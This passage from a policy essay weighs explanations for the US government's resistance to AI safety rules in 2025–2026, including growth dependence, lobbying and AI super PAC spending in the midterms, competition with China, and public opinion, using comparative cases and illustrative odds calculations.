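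Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting incidents, and SB 53 adopted much of this. He signed it exactly a year after his veto. The state's finances had become more dependent on AI, and this dependence alone would have made him less willing to sign. But the bill had changed, and no longer required audits or set fines tied to the cost of training.

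The California case therefore contradicts the claim that dependence prevents safety rules, but it fits the weaker prediction that a dependent government will choose rules investors can tolerate. Lobbying explains the case equally well. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and most of the other large labs opposed it less strongly than they had opposed SB 1047.

Chips made up about a fifth of South Korea's exports in 2024, and much of the demand for its memory chips came from American data centers. Its parliament still passed one of the world's broadest AI laws, which requires labels on AI-generated content, human oversight of AI in fields such as health care and lending, and risk management for the largest models. The law is also partly industrial policy, since it directs the government to support AI data centers. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised not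 to impose fines for at least the first year.

South Korea is a weaker counterexample than it first appears. Samsung and SK Hynix sell memory to companies such as Nvidia, and a Korean rule on chatbots doesn't affect those sales. The investment South Korea relies on is mostly American, so its parliament could regulate AI without threatening that investment. A fairer test would be a Korean rule that restricted chip factories.

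The EU AI Act's main duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to apply in August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay, and the EU has since moved the deadline to December 2027. The delay was partly practical, because the technical standards that companies needed to follow were late. But the Commission also wanted to cut costs and make Europe more competitive, and dozens of large European companies had asked for a two-year pause.

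Governments with little AI investment can evidently be reluctant to regulate too, because they hope to attract it. They want growth, but they don't depend on an existing boom. The EU also didn't delay its duties for developers of general-purpose models, which took effect in August 2025. Those rules cover the frontier labs, most of which are American. The EU was thus more cautious about burdening the many European businesses that use AI than about burdening foreign labs, as a government concerned about its own economy would be.

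In November 2026, the news outlet ifeng reported that China's economic planning agency had promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards. The promise is notable because the agency is responsible for growth. It is not a law, however, and the government put a comprehensive AI law on its legislative agenda in 2023 without passing one. Chinese officials also don't face competitive elections, so the theory that voters punish governments for slow growth applies less directly.

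American officials who resist AI rules in order to compete with China are mistaken if they think China has none. It already requires developers of public chatbots to register them and undergo security assessments. But those requirements largely control content, and an American official could reasonably doubt that China would accept limits on its models' capabilities.

### What AI money bought in 2026

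The AI industry had influence in Washington before growth estimates became well known. It began spending heavily on Trump's incoming administration in late 2024, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Large technology companies gave millions of dollars to the inauguration. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for protection from state AI laws, two months before House Republicans proposed the moratorium. Lobbying fits this sequence better than growth dependence as an explanation.

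Still, a donation followed by a favorable decision is weak evidence that the money caused it, because donors also give to politicians who already agree with them. Raw Story's *'Blockbuster story' links $50 million pro-Trump contributions to death of major safeguard* (2026) cites an investigation that summarized the pattern as "money in, regulations out". But Republicans had promised to repeal Biden's order before the inaugural gifts arrived. Donors also don't all want the same thing. In 2024, Elon Musk spent more than $250 million to help Trump and other Republicans, and he publicly supported SB 1047 that same year.

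The industry later turned to Congress, and its companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and nonprofit groups before the midterms, by Campaign Legal Center's count. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). For comparison, the four largest hyperscalers plan to spend about $83 million an hour on capex in 2026.

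The money came from two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard. Its largest donors are the venture investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, who together gave $25 million. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million, and that the company gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that it not use the money for elections.

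| Race | Leading the Future and allies | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | | Graham lost |
| Florida 25th District | $0.26 million for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $0.86 million for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
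| Montana 1st District | $0.59 million for Aaron Flint (R) | | Flint lost |
| Nebraska Senate | | $0.27 million for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

Almost 30% of the $79 million went into the New York primary, where Leading the Future wanted to defeat Bores, who had co-written the state's RAISE Act. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also supported AI regulation and had campaigned on AI safety, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

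After that the two networks became cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. In South Carolina the money may have hurt Graham, whose opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points in a strongly Republican state. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said before the election that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

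*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counted AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together and found that their side lost nine of the first 12 competitive races called. That record mostly reflects crypto, which accounted for $170 million of the $250 million. The election also swung against Republicans. Most of those backed by either AI network lost, including some whom Public First supported, so the results are a poor measure of what voters thought about AI rules. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits opposition to data centers with shaping key races as Democrats won control of Congress, but high fuel prices and an unpopular war would have hurt the president's party anyway.

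A super PAC can influence a legislator without winning elections. The AI networks copied the crypto industry's strategy of building a large fund and using it to punish opponents. A member of Congress who expects $8 million of hostile advertising may decide not to sponsor a safety bill without anyone outside the office knowing. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) argues that much of the crypto groups' leverage came from this fear and that their losses have weakened it. If the same is true of AI groups, the lobbying explanation would predict more support for safety rules in the new Congress, even if AI investment continues to grow.

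### When the lab leaders asked for limits

On September 12, 2026, Amodei warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. Garekar reports that Amodei called on the labs to slow down together, accept outside scrutiny and focus on safety. He also asked democratic governments to coordinate safety standards and negotiate with authoritarian ones. Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call. Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, indicated that they agreed.

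Amodei wanted legal limits because a lab that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals. *The MAGA Plot(s) to Destroy Humanity* (Krugman, 2026) quotes him as writing that regulation of all American frontier companies "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". Within two days, Trump had called the concerns a hoax.

This episode counts against the simplest version of the lobbying explanation, in which the government does what the leading AI companies ask. Growth dependence explains it better, because a mandatory slowdown could reduce investment and share prices even if every lab's chief executive favored it. A government that needed the investment would therefore have reason to refuse.

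However, the other explanations also predict a refusal. A slowdown could help China, as Trump argued that week. Conservatives who distrust regulation often distrust it more when large companies request it. In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, the columnist Timothy Carney (2026) objected that big business was "the father of the regulations" and so had no need to capture the regulators. David Sacks made a similar complaint.

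Lobbying can also explain the refusal if other parts of the industry mattered more to Trump. Nvidia sells more chips when labs compete to build larger models, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has dismissed AI risks as overblown. Trump made his "hoax" remark in a phone call to Huang. Andreessen and Horowitz were funding a campaign for light regulation at the same time. The lab leaders lost the argument, but that doesn't show that AI companies lacked influence.

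### Public opinion

Most Americans want AI rules. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a research group focused on technology and national security, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. By September 2026, more than 75% had fears or concerns about the growth of AI, according to a CNN poll cited in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026). Gallup also found that seven in 10 Americans opposed data centers in their area.

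Opposition to AI now also crosses party lines among activists. Oliphant (2026) reports in *As Washington freaks out over AI, Trump declares full speed ahead* that in September Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Senator Bernie Sanders jointly urged the government to slow down the AI race. In Congress the parties are further apart, at least on data centers. Newsweek scored every member from one (skeptic) to five (booster), and Rouhandeh reports averages of 3.64 for Republicans and 1.97 for Democrats. Scores on AI policy as a whole were more mixed.

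Democratic campaigns used the issue heavily. Tech Oversight, which campaigns against large technology companies, found in *The AI Election* (2026) that advertisements about "tech accountability" ran in 136 federal and gubernatorial races, compared with two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. Most of them connected technology companies and data centers with the cost of living or corruption, and only some warned about the dangers of AI itself.

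Culpepper's theory predicts that such attention will reduce business influence. Trump at first became more defiant, but within weeks he had obtained voluntary safety commitments from the labs and appointed a task force. In November he said he didn't mind guardrails. The timing is consistent with public pressure, but the hacking incidents and intelligence warnings of those months could have caused the same changes.

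### Predictions and results

| Explanation | What fits | What does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Growth dependence | Help for construction; growth arguments since November 2025; refusal of a slowdown | The policy began before the growth figures; officials attacked cheap state rules but spared most siting rules |
| Competition with China | Trump's 2024 remarks; refusal of a slowdown; security reviews | Looser controls on chip sales to China; opposition to disclosure rules that barely slow the labs |
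| Opposition on principle | The 2024 platform; resistance to cheap rules | Restrictions on Anthropic's models; the government's stake in Intel; the proposed tax on building abroad |
| Lobbying and campaign money | OpenAI's request before the moratorium; the shorter review period | Rejection of the lab leaders' call; no national preemption so far |
| Personal stakes | Support for data centers and share prices | The policy predates American Data Centers; the proposed tax could hurt companies whose shares Trump owns |

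No explanation accounts for every decision. Opposition to regulation on principle fits the start of the policy best, but the administration has bought shares in Intel and takes a cut of Nvidia's sales, so it does not oppose government intervention in general. It seems to object mainly to safety and anti-discrimination rules that Democrats favor, so partisanship may be a better name for this motive than principle.

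The failure of preemption is weak evidence against the lobbying explanation, because it shows only that companies didn't get everything they wanted. It is equally weak evidence against growth dependence. When the Senate rejected the moratorium on July 1, 2025, senators had not yet seen the figures showing that technology investment had supplied most of the economic growth in the first half of the year.

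### What a few cases can show

California's law disproves the claim that a government dependent on AI investment will never impose safety rules. The EU's delay shows that a government can postpone AI rules without an AI boom of its own. But these few cases can't show how much each motive mattered, because the governments differ in too many other ways, such as their voters, legal systems and relations with China.

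The American decisions also provide less evidence than their number suggests. A simple calculation shows why. When two explanations compete, new evidence changes the odds between them as follows:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if A is true / probability of the evidence if B is true)

Suppose a reader starts with even odds on whether growth dependence or partisan principle started the policy. The reader thinks an order like the one in January 2025 had a 20% chance of appearing so early if growth dependence started the policy, and an 80% chance if partisan principle did. The odds for growth dependence become 0.2/0.8, or one to four, so its probability falls from 50% to 20%. These percentages are invented, and a reader who thought Stargate had already impressed Trump would give the early order a higher chance under growth dependence.

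Trump's refusal of a slowdown might have been 90% likely under both explanations, in which case it doesn't change the odds, however prominent it was. The May 2025 moratorium isn't independent evidence, so it would be wrong to multiply the odds by 0.2/0.8 again for it. Many of the same people, with the same beliefs, supported both measures.

### Whether growth sustains the policy

A motive that didn't start a policy can still keep it in place. Imagine an official who resists safety rules as long as the reasons for resisting outweigh public pressure for them. The scores here are invented:

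| Period | Other motives | Growth | Total | Public pressure | With growth | Without growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 6 | 1 | 7 | 3 | Resists | Resists |
| Late 2026 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 8 | Resists | Gives in |

In early 2025, growth makes no difference to the decision. By late 2026, public pressure has risen so much that the official would give in to it if not for the growth motive. Someone who looked only at the policy's beginning would wrongly conclude that growth was irrelevant.

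Several facts fit this pattern. Supporting AI companies became much more politically damaging between 2025 and 2026, yet Trump continued to oppose binding rules. His growth arguments became prominent only after the policy was in place, and by the end of 2025 many officials believed that the economy depended on AI. When he defended data centers in August 2026, he promised jobs and lower taxes.

But other motives became stronger over the same period. Leading the Future launched in August 2025, the Trump family's investments grew, and AI models became more useful for hacking and war, which raised the stakes of competition with China. In 2026, the White House also justified most of its formal proposals on grounds of competitiveness and security. Growth may therefore have helped sustain the policy, but the record so far doesn't show that Trump would have given in without that growth.

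The next two years may provide a better test. Goldman Sachs expects the boost to growth from AI investment to peak by the first half of 2027 and then shrink, while competition with China is unlikely to fade at the same time. If donations and public opinion stayed roughly the same and officials became more willing to accept costly rules as AI's contribution declined, that would be good evidence that growth had been holding them back. A sudden crash would be harder to interpret, because officials might protect the industry more in the hope of reviving it.
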